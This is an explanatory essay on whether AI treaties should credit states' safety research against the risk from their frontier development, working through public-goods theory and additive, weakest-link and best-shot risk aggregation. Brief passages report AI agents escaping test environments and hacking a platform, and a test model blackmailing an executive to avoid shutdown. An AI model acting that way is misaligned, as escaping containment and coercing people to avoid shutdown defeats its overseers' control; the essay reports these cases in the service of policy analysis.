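# Crediting states for reducing AI risk: whether safety contributions can offset frontier development

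## What it would mean to credit a state for reducing AI risk

Crediting a state for reducing AI risk means counting the safety it provides to other countries against the risk its own AI industry creates. The issue arises in international agreements on frontier development, which is the building and deployment of AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. A country that hosts this work may also fund research, tools and tests that make AI safer elsewhere. An agreement could treat the two separately, or it could subtract the risk the country reduces abroad from the risk it creates at home, much as a carbon offset lets a company count emissions avoided elsewhere against its own.

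In an invented case, a state is home to several of the leading AI developers and has joined a treaty that limits how much danger each party's AI activity may create. It also funds a large public programme on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Developers in many other countries use the programme's published results. When the treaty comes up for review, the state's negotiators ask for lighter obligations, arguing that the treaty should credit their country for making everyone safer.

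The danger in this case is the state's gross hazard, which is the yearly probability of catastrophe from its own AI activity, after its safeguards and before any credit. The alignment programme is a contribution, something a state does to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe beyond its own projects. A credit is the amount by which a contribution reduces what the agreement counts against the state or requires of it. Netting means subtracting credits from gross hazard, so that the agreement regulates only the difference.

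Suppose the treaty caps each state's hazard at 1 in 1,000 a year. A state's gross hazard is 1.5 in 1,000, and assessors judge that its programme lowers the hazard from other countries by 0.6 in 1,000. The state exceeds the cap unless this reduction is netted against its gross hazard, which brings its counted hazard down to 0.9 in 1,000 even though its own laboratories are as dangerous as before. Nobody can measure these probabilities this precisely today. The subtraction also assumes that national hazards add up, which is only one possible aggregation rule (a rule for combining national hazards or safety efforts into one global level).

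The negotiators' request raises a familiar dispute over burden-sharing, or how the parties to an agreement divide its costs. The best-known principle is the UN climate convention's "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share the duty to act, but how much each must do depends on its part in causing the problem and its means of addressing it. Developing countries had feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, according to *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese and other institutions.

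The state in the example has a weak claim under that principle. It contributes heavily to the danger and has ample means to reduce it, so its alignment programme looks like the larger share of the work that it already owed, and a state earns no credit for meeting an existing duty. Its negotiators can answer that the treaty set their country's duties without counting the programme, so the programme goes beyond those duties. The claim depends largely on whether the treaty already expects contributions from the states most able to make them.

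Governments are already arguing about who should bear the burden of slowing AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026. Pakistan's foreign minister took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable access. A credit that only rich states could earn would add to these complaints, because it would loosen the rules for the countries already ahead. Credits for sharing tools and expertise might ease the complaints a little.

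### Three duties a credit could reduce

"Lighter duties" could mean several things, the most consequential being a higher limit on frontier development itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a typical design, a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI system. A credit against such a ceiling would let one state train larger systems than the others, which would probably raise its gross hazard. The extra danger might also grow over time. Finke points out that, even under a fixed ceiling, better algorithms and training data would let developers train more capable systems each year with the same computing power.

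A credit against a state's financial share is milder. *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which scientists from China and the West produced at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposes a series of international research funds. Published versions differ on the size of the funds. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, they grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives a target of a third. If states owed payments to such funds, a government with a large national programme might ask to count its domestic spending as payment. This would not directly make any laboratory more dangerous. But the scientists wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to contribute so that the research would stay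 independent, and a state that funded its own programme instead would weaken that independence.

The third possibility is relief from reporting and inspection, for example from registering large models, disclosing serious incidents or admitting outside auditors. This relief permits no additional development, but it is an odd reward because inspectors need that information to estimate the state's gross hazard. Without the estimate, the other parties cannot tell whether the credit is large enough to cover the hazard.

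### Safeguards at home and contributions elsewhere

A state should not receive credit for safety measures already reflected in its gross hazard. These include developers testing systems before release, restricting access to dangerous functions and being able to shut down a system that misbehaves. If the hazard would be 4 in 1,000 without these safeguards and is 1.5 in 1,000 with them, the state's figure already includes the reduction of 2.5 in 1,000, and a credit would count it twice.

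Real programmes will often affect risk both at home and abroad. Developers at home may adopt a new alignment method before anyone abroad does, and then only the effect abroad is a contribution. A contribution can even increase risk at home. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed an international AI Safety Project, a joint research body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and doubted that drawing safety researchers away from the frontier companies would be worthwhile. A state that moved its best people from company safety teams into a public institute could earn a credit while its gross hazard went up.

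Four kinds of contribution come up most often in this debate.

- **Public safety research** produces findings that anyone may read. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel is a UN body, but a national institute could publish the same sort of analysis.
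- **Open alignment tools** are working software or methods for making AI systems safer, free for others to use. A government might commission a program that lets developers inspect a model's internal workings, and release it to all of them.
- **Shared evaluations** are tests of AI systems that several countries design, run or learn from together. The United States promoted an international network of AI safety institutes and has cooperated with other countries on joint testing of frontier models, as the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records.
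- **Defensive technologies** limit the harm that dangerous AI can do. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the use of powerful models such as Mythos to find software flaws at scale, so that defenders can patch them before attackers arrive. Mythos is a company's product. A state would be making a contribution if it paid to run such a model on widely used software and gave away the repairs.

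### Why safety knowledge is a public good

The economic argument for credits starts from the fact that other countries benefit from this work without paying for it. Economists call something a public good if it is non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish stocks are rivalrous, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and satellite networks are excludable, because an operator can refuse service.

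Safety knowledge can often be shared without depriving anyone of it, and it is often hard to keep from others. If researchers publish a better way to detect deception in AI systems, a second laboratory can use the method without taking it from the first. A company may hold a result back for a while under intellectual property law, but Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread because the field is used to open publication. The computing power, money and skilled people needed to produce that knowledge are scarce, and a researcher hired by one employer is unavailable to others. Whoever does safety research therefore bears its costs, though everyone can benefit from the results.

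States spend too little on reducing AI risk when the benefits are shared. Suppose a research programme costs 10 units and brings a benefit of 3 to each of ten states. The total benefit is 30, three times the cost, but no state acting alone would pay 10 to receive 3. Each would rather wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. A credit worth slightly more than 7 would make it worthwhile for one state to fund the programme. Overcoming free-riding in this way is the best economic reason for having credits.

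This reasoning fails if one state has enough at stake to fund the programme anyway. Suppose the country with the leading developers would itself gain 12 from the programme. It would then fund the work without any reward, and the credit would produce no additional safety work. Blomquist and colleagues consider this possibility using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", meaning actors with the resources and the incentive to provide a public good whatever others do. The states most likely to ask for credits are great powers, which Blomquist and colleagues suggest might be in this position on AI safety.

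Blomquist and colleagues raise two further difficulties with treating AI safety as a global public good. First, safety and capability are hard to separate. Better tools for understanding a model may also help developers build a stronger one, so rival powers may prefer to keep those tools private. Second, it is natural at present to hold the leading companies and their governments responsible for the danger, and describing safety as a common good that all must provide can weaken that accountability. Credits would weaken it further if they let a state responsible for much of the danger appear in the treaty's accounts as a benefactor. The paper does not recommend particular policies.

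### What declarations and treaty proposals contain

The IDAIS statement from Venice says that, because the risks of AI are global, it is necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good" and to work towards governing those risks globally. It says states should fund their AI safety institutes adequately, set up national authorities able to respond to AI incidents, and in the longer term build an international regime that prevents the development of models posing global catastrophic risks. Developers of the most capable systems, it says, should have to show that those systems are safe before deploying them. The statement mentions incentives, such as making market access depend on compliance with global standards, but it has no provision for a state to do less of one thing because it has done more of another.

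Other groups have used the same phrase for different things. In Blomquist and colleagues' comparison of four texts from 2024, the Venice scientists use it to mean technical safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, a statement by 21 researchers and policy specialists, uses it to mean scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report released in Shanghai that July uses it for the ability to govern AI, and a UN advisory body includes infrastructure and training for poorer countries. An agreement on credits would have to choose among these meanings. Under the UN body's reading, a state might claim credit for building data centres abroad, which could do little for safety and might spread the capacity to develop dangerous systems.

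Governments moved closer to commitments in the autumn of 2026, though still in general language. In September, 22 leaders, none of them American or Chinese, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and exploration of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, followed in November. Its signatories spoke of a "common responsibility" and held that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety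 group CeSIA objected that the call had no means of enforcement.

The United States and China have agreed on something narrower, a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI scheduled for November. They announced both after a summit in Washington in September, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel sets no ceiling or payment that a credit could reduce. The American government is also not keen on the sort of international body that would have to calculate a credit. At a Security Council meeting in September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

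A web search in late 2026 found no agreement or official proposal that grants states credits for reducing AI risk. The closest idea it found is one that Finke examines for ending or loosening a treaty. The parties would agree in advance on a "relaxation condition", and the ceiling on computing power would rise once it was met. One candidate condition is progress in "preparedness", which covers both alignment research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI, such as stronger cyberattacks. A council of experts might decide when progress was sufficient, but Finke considers the best way to judge this an open problem. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting the condition, whatever its purpose.

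Here too, safety research allows more development, but the limit on development rises for every party at once, and only after someone has judged the development itself to be safe enough. This prevents one state from taking greater risks because it contributed to safety elsewhere. It does not solve the free-rider problem, since a state that paid for none of the research would gain the same freedom as a state that paid for all of it.

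## Credits when national risks add up

Netting a state's safety contributions against the risk from its frontier development is simple subtraction only if the aggregation rule is additive, meaning that global risk is the sum of national risks. Addition is a reasonable starting point when any one country's AI projects could cause a global catastrophe on their own, but it would be wrong if the least safe state or the best single safety effort determined the outcome.

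### When hazards can be added

Take three invented states. A has a gross hazard of 2% a year, B of 1% and C of 0.5%. Suppose the hazards are independent, so that a catastrophe from one state's projects is no more or less likely because of what happens in the others. The world gets through the year only if all three states do, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 96.53%. The remaining 3.47% is the global hazard. For any number of states, where p_i is the hazard of state i and Π means multiplying the terms for all of them together, the formula is

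P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Adding the hazards gives 3.5%. This is slightly too high because it counts twice any year in which two states both cause a catastrophe. Such years are very rare when hazards are this small. A and B would both cause a catastrophe in 2% of 1% of years, or one year in 5,000.

Biosecurity researchers have used the same formula for laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) puts the chance that an infected worker carries a pathogen out undetected at 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the formula gives an 18% chance of at least one escape, against 20% by addition. The paper's worst case of 2.4% a year, derived from an official risk assessment for a planned facility in Kansas, gives 91% by the formula and an impossible 240% by addition. Klotz (2015)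 extended the calculation to 30 laboratories. At 0.02% a year the formula gives 5.8%, close to the sum of 6%, but at 0.2% it gives 45%, against a sum of 60%.

Large national hazards would distort credits in the same way. If three states had yearly hazards of 40%, 30% and 20%, the global hazard would be 66.4% rather than 90%. Shutting down every AI project in the third state would lower it by 8.4 points, to 58%, rather than by 20 points, because in many of the years when that state would have caused a catastrophe, another state would have caused one anyway. A treaty that granted 20 points for the shutdown would credit the state with more than twice the real reduction. The reduction also depends on what the other states do. If the first two had already eliminated their own hazards, the same shutdown would lower the global hazard by the full 20 points.

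Risks add exactly when each probability p is converted to a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The three large hazards become 0.51, 0.36 and 0.22, and their sum, 1.09, converts back to 66.4%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses these units, where a hazard of 1% a month for a year is a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. Its model adds up the hazards of competing companies, so the same method could cover the laboratories within a state. A treaty could record risks this way, but negotiators would still have to convert the totals back into probabilities to see how much safer a contribution makes the world.

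A treaty cannot avoid the problem by dividing the global probability among the states either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides it between a leading country and a follower racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assigns each possible catastrophe to the country that would cause it first, so the national shares add up to the global figure. In a full-speed race, the leader's share is 67 percentage points and the follower's is 13, for a total of 80%. But if the leader raced alone, the chance of catastrophe would still be 75%, so removing the follower would lower the global probability by only about 5 points, much less than the follower's share.

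Whether simple addition is accurate enough therefore depends on how dangerous frontier development is, and the published models use very different baseline risks, which are assumed rather than measured. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses 1% over about a decade, low enough for addition to be almost exact. Gan uses 75% over 18 months. That figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

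### What a shared tool is worth

Now suppose A develops and publishes a safety tool that cuts the hazard of every state that adopts it by 30%. If all three states adopt it, A's hazard falls from 2% to 1.4%, B's from 1% to 0.7% and C's from 0.5% to 0.35%. The sum falls by 1.05 percentage points, from 3.5% to 2.45%.

Only the reduction in risk from other countries counts as A's contribution. B's hazard falls by 0.30 points and C's by 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The contribution depends on how widely other states and developers adopt the tool. If B adopts it and C does not, the contribution is 0.30. If neither does, it is zero, regardless of how good the tool is or how much A spent on it. A treaty that granted the full 0.45 on the day of publication would credit A for adoption that might never happen.

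The other 0.6 points are the fall in A's own hazard, which its new gross hazard of 1.4% already reflects. Subtracting the contribution of 0.45 points leaves a counted hazard of 0.95%. The treaty could instead subtract the whole 1.05 points from the old 2% and get the same figure. Subtracting the whole 1.05 points from the new 1.4% would wrongly count A's own safeguards twice and give 0.35%.

The double count would be easy to miss. One office might update each state's gross hazard every year while another assessed the total effect of that state's safety programmes. Both could do their work correctly, and the error would arise only when someone combined the two figures.

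A contribution measured in points also depends on how dangerous the other states are. If B's hazard had been 2% instead of 1%, the same tool would have cut B's hazard by 0.60 points, and A's contribution would have been 0.75 points. So a state's credit could grow without it doing anything new, because other states had become more reckless.

A's own frontier work might be part of the reason. In Gan's two-country model, the follower learns from the leader, closing about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, and this spread of knowledge accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan inferred these figures from assumptions about how quickly a follower could catch up, not from observations of any real country. Still, if capability spreads even half as easily, a leading state raises other states' hazard as well as its own. Crediting A for the safety it provides to others without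 counting the danger it spreads to them would overstate its contribution.

### How netting uses up the benefit

The tool makes the world safer by 1.05 points as long as nobody responds by taking more risk, but netting permits that response. If A receives a credit of 0.45 and uses it to add 0.45 points of new hazard, its gross hazard rises to 1.85% and the global sum to 2.9%. The global sum is then 0.6 points lower than before the tool, which equals the tool's reduction of A's domestic hazard. If the treaty credits A with all 1.05 points and A uses them, the sum returns to 3.5%, leaving the world with more frontier development and no safer than before the tool.

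A fixed cap can produce the same result even when the accounts are correct. Suppose the treaty limits A's counted hazard to 2%, its level before the tool. With a correct credit of 0.45, A may raise its gross hazard to 2.45%. A can therefore add 1.05 points to its new level of 1.4%, using both the credit and the room the tool created under the cap, which returns the global sum to 3.5%. If the treaty makes the double-counting error and subtracts 1.05, A may go up to 3.05%, and the world ends up more dangerous than if the tool had never existed.

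| Yearly hazard, with B and C using the tool except in the first row | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 2.00% | 1.00% | 0.50% | 3.50% |
| All adopt, no new development | 1.40% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 2.45% |
| A adds 0.45 points | 1.85% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 2.90% |
| A uses its 2% cap in full, no credit | 2.00% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 3.05% |
| A uses its cap and a correct credit | 2.45% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 3.50% |
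| A uses its cap and a double-counted credit | 3.05% | 0.70% | 0.35% | 4.10% |

A defender of netting can reply that A might never have published the tool without the credit, in which case the total would also have been 3.5% and the world would have lost nothing. That is correct, but it is a modest case for a treaty meant to reduce risk, because full netting at best keeps the total where it was, and any overestimate of the contribution pushes it higher. A smaller credit would preserve some of the reduction in risk. If the treaty granted A half of its 0.45 points, the total could rise no higher than 3.275%.

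Gan's two-country simulations suggest that the exchange could be much worse when hazards are large. In one set, both countries continue until each has built AI that surpasses human scientists. If the leader races at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 99%, and it falls only to 94% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. In another version, the leader cuts the share of its computing power devoted to making AI more capable from 50% to 7.7% and raises the share devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe is then 90% if safety progress isn't shared and 35% if it is.

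In this model, the risk is slightly higher when a leader shares its safety work and races (94%) than when it holds back and shares nothing (90%). The rounded figures imply that sharing removes a similar amount of cumulative hazard in both settings, about 1.8 when the leader races and 1.9 when it holds back. But when the leader races, sharing lowers the risk by only a few percentage points because so much hazard remains. The exact percentages come from an illustrative scenario and deserve little trust, but the formula for independent hazards implies that a contribution reduces risk most when the remaining risk is low. A leader that used its credit to return to full speed would therefore undo most of the risk reduction that earned it the credit.

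### Safety knowledge as a shared multiplier

Real safety work accumulates over many years and many projects, so a model with a single tool is too simple. A common way to extend it is to treat safety as a stock of knowledge that scales down everyone's hazard:

R = H · g(S)

Here H is the underlying hazard, the total that all states would create without shared safety knowledge. S is the stock of that knowledge, g(S) is the fraction of the hazard that remains once states apply it, and R is the resulting global hazard. In the example with full adoption, H is 3.5%, the tool makes g equal to 0.7, and R is 2.45%.

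When frontier development doubles H, the amount of additional safety work the world needs depends on the shape of g. That amount is the important quantity for credits.

One possible form for g is exponential, g = e^(−kS), where k measures how much each unit of safety work achieves. Cancelling a doubling of H requires halving g, which takes ln2/k (about 0.69/k) more units of safety work. Every doubling requires the same amount, however much work came before. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses this form with k equal to 1 and safety knowledge growing by 0.086 units a month, so cancelling one doubling takes about eight months of safety research at the normal rate. Cancelling three doublings, which multiply H by eight, takes about two years.

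g could also follow a power law, g = S^(−β). Halving g then requires multiplying the whole stock of safety knowledge by 2^(1/β). With β = 0.5, one doubling of H requires four times as much safety knowledge as the world has, and three doublings require 64 times as much. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) uses a hazard of this kind, which rises with a power of total consumption and falls with a power of total safety spending. If society devotes a fixed share of its resources to safety and both totals grow, the hazard eventually falls to zero if the exponent on safety spending is larger than the exponent on consumption, rises without limit if it is smaller, and settles at a constant level only if the two are equal.

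Aschenbrenner's result matters for any treaty with a fixed exchange rate, such as one unit of extra frontier development for each unit of safety work. Under the power law with β = 0.5, doubling both H and S raises the global hazard by 41%, and the hazard keeps rising if states keep trading at that rate. Under the exponential form, the same rate raises the hazard until S reaches 1/k and then lowers it, so whether the rate is safe depends on which form holds.

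Safety spending may be unable to remove some of the danger. Jones assumes that it can eliminate only a fraction of the risk, with a baseline of one half, and treats that fraction as highly uncertain. If half of the underlying hazard is irreducible and the shared multiplier H doubles, the irreducible part alone is as large as the whole of the old H. If states had already done any safety work before the doubling, no further amount could bring the risk back to its earlier level. A credit for frontier development would then permit an increase in risk that safety spending could not reverse.

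There is no good evidence for choosing among these forms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the exponential form, states that the productivity of safety research is unknown. Gan's figure of 0.086 comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project that third-party safety assessments and a government risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. How H responds to development is also uncertain. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use two cautious alternatives to a power law. In one, the hazard grows in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of the economy adds the same amount to the hazard. In the other, the hazard never exceeds an upper limit. More development would be easier to offset under either alternative.

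Because the reductions multiply, separate credits can add up to more than the actual reduction in risk. Suppose B publishes a second tool that also cuts hazards by 30% and works independently of A's. Each tool on its own would lower the global sum by 1.05 points. Together they leave 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original hazard, so the sum falls from 3.5% to about 1.72%, a reduction of 1.79 points rather than 2.10. If assessors judged each tool as though the other did not exist, they would give the two states 0.31 points too much credit in total, even before correcting for each state's own safeguards.

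A state might object that H and S are not separate, since faster development also brings better safety technology and the wealth to pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give this idea a formal basis. They find that speeding up technology in general typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage. But they limit this result to accelerations that affect all relevant technologies equally. A credit spent on frontier AI would mainly speed up one of the most dangerous technologies, so their argument does little to help A.

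### Hazards with a common cause

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that national hazards are independent. They may not be, because developers in different countries learn from the same research and may build on the same software. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh described a test in which Anthropic had a model act as a company's email agent. The model discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. Most frontier models from other developers also chose blackmail most of the time in the same scenario. The test was a simulation and did not compare countries, but it suggests that systems from separate laboratories can fail in the same way.

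When failures tend to coincide, the global hazard is lower than the sum of the national ones. For A, B and C, it could be anywhere from 2% to 3.5%. At 2%, B and C cause a catastrophe only in years when A does too. Giving them the tool would then not reduce the global hazard, because A would still cause a catastrophe in those years, and A's contribution would be zero instead of 0.45 points.

A less extreme case is a flaw in software that all three states use. Suppose the flaw accounts for 0.4 points of each state's hazard and would strike all of them at once. The states' remaining hazards are independent, at 1.6, 0.6 and 0.1 points. The global hazard is then about 2.7%, since the shared flaw counts only once. If A repairs the flaw and every state installs the repair, the hazards of B and C each fall by 0.4 points, so A might claim a contribution of 0.8, even though the global hazard has fallen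 by only 0.4.

The repair also brings the world no gain until every state has installed it, because the flaw could still cause a catastrophe in any state that had not, whereas each new adopter of A's original tool brought a separate gain. Assessors would have to know which dangers are shared before they could calculate a credit, and national hazard figures do not contain that information.

Hazards can also be linked because one country's success ends the danger from another. In Gan's main scenario, the first country to finish also stops the other's hazard, perhaps through defensive action. Gan assumes this ending to the race rather than deriving it. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if both countries pause for 24 months. If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, the chance is 79% with the same pause. Assessors who agreed on every national hazard could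 therefore still disagree greatly about the value of a contribution.

Official risk assessments have been faulted before for how they treat such links. According to Klotz and Sylvester, the US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a more than 70% chance that a pathogen would escape from the planned Kansas laboratory over its 50-year life, and later lowered the figure to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the new number, partly because of "inappropriate treatment of dependencies". That dispute concerned a single building, whereas a treaty on AI would have to settle similar questions for rival states, each with an interest in the answer.

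### Contributions that fade

Safety work may lose its effect as AI becomes more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) lets the productivity of research vary with capability, but its model, like Gan's, assumes that knowledge, once gained, never loses its effect, so work that halves the hazard today also halves it for every later system. That assumption may hold for a deep theoretical result, but it is less likely to hold for a tool that monitors a model's written reasoning, which would lose much of its value if later models reasoned in a form that people could not read.

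Suppose A's tool cuts hazards by 30% in the first year, 15% in the second and 7.5% in the third, as more capable systems replace those it was designed for. If the underlying hazards of B and C stay the same, A's contribution falls from 0.45 points to about 0.23 and then 0.11. A permanent credit of 0.45 points a year would let A add 1.35 points of hazard over the three years, while its tool would remove only 0.79.

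Rising hazards can hide this decline. If the underlying hazards of B and C double in the second year while the share of the danger that the tool removes falls from 30% to 15%, A's contribution stays at 0.45 points. An assessor who looked only at that number would see no reason to reduce the credit.

The danger from A's use of the credit may also outlast A's contribution. In these models, training a stronger system creates danger as capability increases, and having it in use creates further danger every month. If a state used its credit to train a more capable system, it would impose both dangers, and the second would continue after the safety tool stopped working. Withdrawing the credit would remove that continuing danger only if the state also took the system out of use.

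## Credits when the least safe state or the best single effort decides

When national hazards add up, making any country safer makes the world safer. Under the weakest-link rule, the least safe country determines how safe everyone is, so helping any other country achieves nothing. Under the best-shot rule, safety depends only on the largest single effort, and smaller efforts add nothing.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced both rules in 1983. His example of a weakest link, as Arce and Sandler (2001) recount in *Transnational public goods*, was a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch keeps nobody drier. Their example of a best shot is research in which the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough that everyone can use. If x_i is what participant i contributes and X is the level that everyone gets, the rules are:

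- Addition: X = Σ x_i
- Weakest link: X = min(x_i)
- Best shot: X = max(x_i)

Free-riding is less tempting under the weakest-link rule than under addition, because a state that does less than the others lowers its own safety by the full amount of the shortfall. But the rule does not guarantee enough safety. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) worked through the case of two participants. Suppose one state would provide safety up to a level of 6 if the other did the same, and the other would go up to 9. Neither gains by exceeding the other, so they will reach 6 at most. The efficient level is between 6 and 9, but the less willing state would lose by raising its safety to that level unless the other compensated it.

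The two states might not even reach 6. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that any matched level from zero to the lowest preferred level is stable. If both states are at 2, neither gains by moving up alone. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported Hirshleifer's expectation that participants would settle on the best of the stable levels. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing its exact level. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one person's low contribution, but it had no effect on contributions when they were added together. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success under both rules, especially the weakest-link rule. States in this position might gain more from an assurance that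 the others will move too than from a credit.

### How the rules fit AI safety

Blomquist and colleagues apply different rules to different parts of AI safety. They treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, which needs broad participation. They compare this to the control of ozone-destroying chemicals, which required both producing and consuming countries to take part. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they want in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one unmonitored country can spread to the rest. They suggest fundamental advances in robustness or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) as single best shots. They would concentrate resources on such problems and then make sure that the solutions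 reach everyone.

This is a reasonable way to plan safety work, but it does not settle how much credit a contribution deserves. Blomquist and colleagues classify activities, whereas the value of a credit depends on the danger that the activity reduces. One activity may reduce two dangers that fall under different rules. Better monitoring in a country, for example, might prevent accidents there, which add to accidents elsewhere. It might also prevent the theft of a model that thieves could have stolen from another country instead.

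### When only the largest hazard counts

A high hazard means a low level of safety, so under the weakest-link rule the global hazard equals the largest national one:

P = max(p_i)

With hazards of 2% for A, 1% for B and 0.5% for C, P is 2%, compared with about 3.5% under addition. If A gives B and C the tool that cuts hazards by 30%, its contribution is zero, compared with 0.45 points under addition. Even if A also uses the tool and lowers its own hazard to 1.4%, it remains the most dangerous of the three, so the improvements in B and C still make no difference.

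B can earn a credit by helping A. If B cuts A's hazard by 30%, the global hazard falls from 2% to 1.4% and B earns 0.6 points. If B cuts A's hazard by 60%, to 0.8%, the global hazard falls only to 1%, because B, with its own hazard of 1%, is now the weakest link. B earns 1.0 point instead of 1.2, and further help to A would earn nothing until B reduced its own hazard.

| Change | Effect on global hazard if hazards add | Effect if only the largest counts |
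|---|---|---|
| A cuts the hazards of B and C by 30% | −0.45 points | 0 |
| B cuts A's hazard by 30% | −0.60 points | −0.60 points |
| B cuts A's hazard by 60% | −1.20 points | −1.00 point |
| B lets its own hazard rise from 1% to 1.9% | +0.90 points | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to this way of counting, which is that strict weakest-link accounting removes debits as well as credits. B and C could each expand frontier development until their hazard reached 1.9%, and the treaty would debit neither because A would still be at 2%. If accidents in the three countries are independent, the true global hazard would then rise from about 3.5% to 5.7%, while the treaty's figure stayed at 2%.

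The same accounting gives B a reason not to help A. B can expand without raising the global hazard until its own hazard reaches A's, so it starts with 1 point of room. Cutting A's hazard to 1.4% would leave B only 0.4 points, and a credit of 0.6 would just make up for the loss. The larger cut would leave B no room, and the credit of 1.0 would again only replace what B had lost. With either credit, B could raise its own hazard to 2%, which would return the global hazard to where it started.

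The weakest-link rule gives a leading AI power no credit for exporting safety tools, which might appeal to negotiators who doubt that such a power deserves any. But under the same rule, only the most dangerous state is responsible for its own growth.

The strict rule is wrong for independent accidents, because a catastrophe that begins in B harms the world whether or not A is more dangerous. Using the largest hazard alone gives the right answer only if B and C never cause a catastrophe in a year when A does not, or if someone deliberately chooses the least safe country.

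### Theft, relocation and open release

A well-informed thief who wants a model's weights would target the state where theft is most likely to succeed. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Suppose A, B and C each hold a copy of the same model, and a thief has time for one attempt, which would succeed 2% of the time in A, 1% in B and 0.5% in C. The thief would choose A. If B helped A lower its figure to 0.8%, the thief would choose B instead, so the chance of a theft would fall by 1 percentage point, less than the 1.2-point drop in A's figure.

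This result requires that the thief can choose a target. Kovenock and Roberson describe a government defending many targets against terrorists as having a weakest-link network, because the government succeeds only if it stops every attack. Independent accidents also meet that condition, since one catastrophe anywhere is a failure, but the largest hazard alone doesn't determine their combined risk. If three separate thieves each tried a different country, the chance that at least one succeeded would again be about 3.5%. The result also requires the copies to be equally valuable, because a thief might attempt a harder break-in to get a more capable model.

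Developers can make a similar choice by moving to a country with weaker rules. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives tax havens as an example of a weakest link, because measures against tax evasion and money laundering fail as long as some countries offer havens and lax financial monitoring. Suppose A requires twelve months of testing before a developer may deploy a powerful model, B requires six and C requires one. If developers can move freely, the effective requirement is one month. Another state that persuaded C to require six months would raise the effective requirement by five months. If A raised its requirement to eighteen months, the effective requirement would not change, and more developers might leave A.

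Blomquist and colleagues classify this problem, which they call "regulatory flight", as one of aggregate effort rather than the weakest link. This has some merit, because frontier developers need specialised chips, large amounts of electricity and skilled staff, and C may be able to host only a few of them. If most development has to stay in A and B, their rules still protect the world from most of the danger, and weakening those rules would do real harm. A treaty based on a pure weakest-link view of relocation would not account for that harm.

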